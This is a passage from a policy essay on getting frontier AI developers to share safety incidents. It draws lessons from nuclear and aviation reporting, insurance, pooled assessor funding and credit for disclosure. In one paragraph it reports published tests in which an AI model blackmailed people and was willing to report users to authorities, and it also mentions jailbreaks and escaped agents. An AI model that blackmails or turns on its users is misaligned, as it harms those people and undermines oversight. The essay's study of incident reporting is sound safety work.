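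The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is an imperfect model for AI. When utilities founded it, most of them sold electricity in their own regions and didn't compete for the same customers. A utility that warned others about a faulty pump lost no sales and would have gained almost nothing by withholding the warning, so sharing was easy to sustain. A frontier developer that shares a training method, however, may lose business to the recipient.

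### What aviation adds

Airlines do compete for customers, which makes them a better comparison. Sandhaus and colleagues write that aviation's reporting systems don't punish people for reporting, use standard formats and have clear rules on who governs the data. The industry has also moved from studying flight recorders after crashes to monitoring data from ordinary flights, so it can learn from problems that harmed nobody.

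Protection from punishment matters especially for near misses, because often only the people involved know about them. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator will usually waive a penalty if the reported violation was unintentional and the person reported it promptly. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

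Airlines can also share much of this information without helping a competitor win passengers. A report that crews misread a warning light contains nothing about fares or routes. Reports of jailbreaks, escaped agents and monitoring failures are probably the nearest equivalents in AI, as long as the developer sharing them removes details of how it trains its models.

Four supports sustained these programmes, and frontier developers have only some of them:

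| Support | How it worked elsewhere | What frontier developers have |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputational loss | One nuclear accident could turn the public against every plant | Partial: a disaster would hurt them all, but a small failure sends customers to rivals |
| Insurers | The nuclear mutual requires INPO membership, and insurers rewarded good practice with discounts | Little: no comparable requirement to join a sharing body |
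| A regulator behind them | The NRC could fine or restrict an operator that ignored its peers | Partial: strongest in the EU, with newer state laws in the United States |
| Protection from punishment | Aviation often spares people who promptly report honest mistakes | Little: some reports are exempt from public records laws, but companies can still face lawsuits |

Insurance is the largest gap in the commercial incentives, because an insurer that won't cover a developer can't offer it a discount for sharing incident reports. Brundage and colleagues cite a Financial Times article headlined "Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts".

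Trout would require developers to carry insurance for catastrophes. He argues that liability alone won't make them careful enough, because a disaster could cost more than a company can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also presents compulsory insurance as promising, but for a different reason. The largest companies could pay a $20 billion claim, and the paper argues that making AI companies keep that much cash available probably wouldn't change their leaders' behaviour. An insurer could still help because it isn't competing in the AI race. It would want fewer disasters whichever company won, and it could pay for research that benefits all its customers.

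### How well the remedies would work

Under pooled funding, every developer would pay into a common fund according to its size, and an independent body would choose each company's assessor. If six developers contributed equally, an assessor that offended one of them would put at most a sixth of the fund at risk, rather than a whole contract. This would help more with assessors that depend on fees than with METR, which already takes no payment but depends on companies for access. The independent body would therefore also need the right to send in an assessor the company didn't choose. The nuclear plants fund INPO themselves, so industry money isn't necessarily a problem when members can't easily leave.

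Banning companies from leaving silently would make it harder for them to bury bad findings, but it could also discourage them from joining, especially those with the most to hide. A fair compromise would let a company leave quietly until the assessor receives its first confidential file. After that, the assessor could announce any departure, and the company could give its reasons. The public could then distinguish a company that cited a leak from one that gave no explanation, although it might not know whether to believe the explanation.

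Legislators could require companies to take part as part of a statutory audit, but getting them to report candidly would be harder. Sandhaus and colleagues found that autonomous-vehicle companies share little beyond what the law requires, and that official crash forms often leave out details researchers need. *On closed-door AI safety research* warns that if the law made companies publish their safety research, they might relabel it as capabilities research or do less of it. A law that named particular tests and required companies to share the results with an assessor would be harder to avoid than a general duty to report known risks.

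Credit for disclosed faults would change the incentives most directly. In the sharing model, suppose that a company earns an extra 0.5 units in every round when it shares, perhaps through lower insurance premiums or lighter penalties. If both share, each now gets 3.5. Withholding gains a company only 0.5 at first, and getting caught costs it 1.5 in every later round. The threshold becomes:

δ ≥ 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5q)

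When the chance of detection, q, is 20 per cent, the credit lowers the minimum δ from 0.83 to about 0.63. Without the credit, q would have to rise to 60 per cent for the same result. The numbers are invented, but they show why modest rewards may work better than an expensive search for cheats.

Disclosure can currently bring a developer criticism instead of credit. One reader of the essay on hoarding recalled many news articles attacking Claude after Anthropic published tests in which the model blackmailed people. Another reader thought some of the criticism was fair, because Anthropic seemed to be presenting Claude's willingness to report users to the authorities as a feature. A third replied that Anthropic had called such behaviour "concerning" in its system card. Whether or not the criticism was fair, a rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

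Any scheme that gives companies credit for reporting their own faults would need limits. A company shouldn't earn much credit by reporting dozens of trivial faults, or by disclosing a fault the day before a journalist exposes it. Regulators could reduce the penalty for failing to prevent a fault but still require the company to compensate anyone the fault harmed. They should also give credit for thorough tests that find nothing, because otherwise a company with few faults would gain little from looking hard for them. They should let an assessor check that those tests could have found something.
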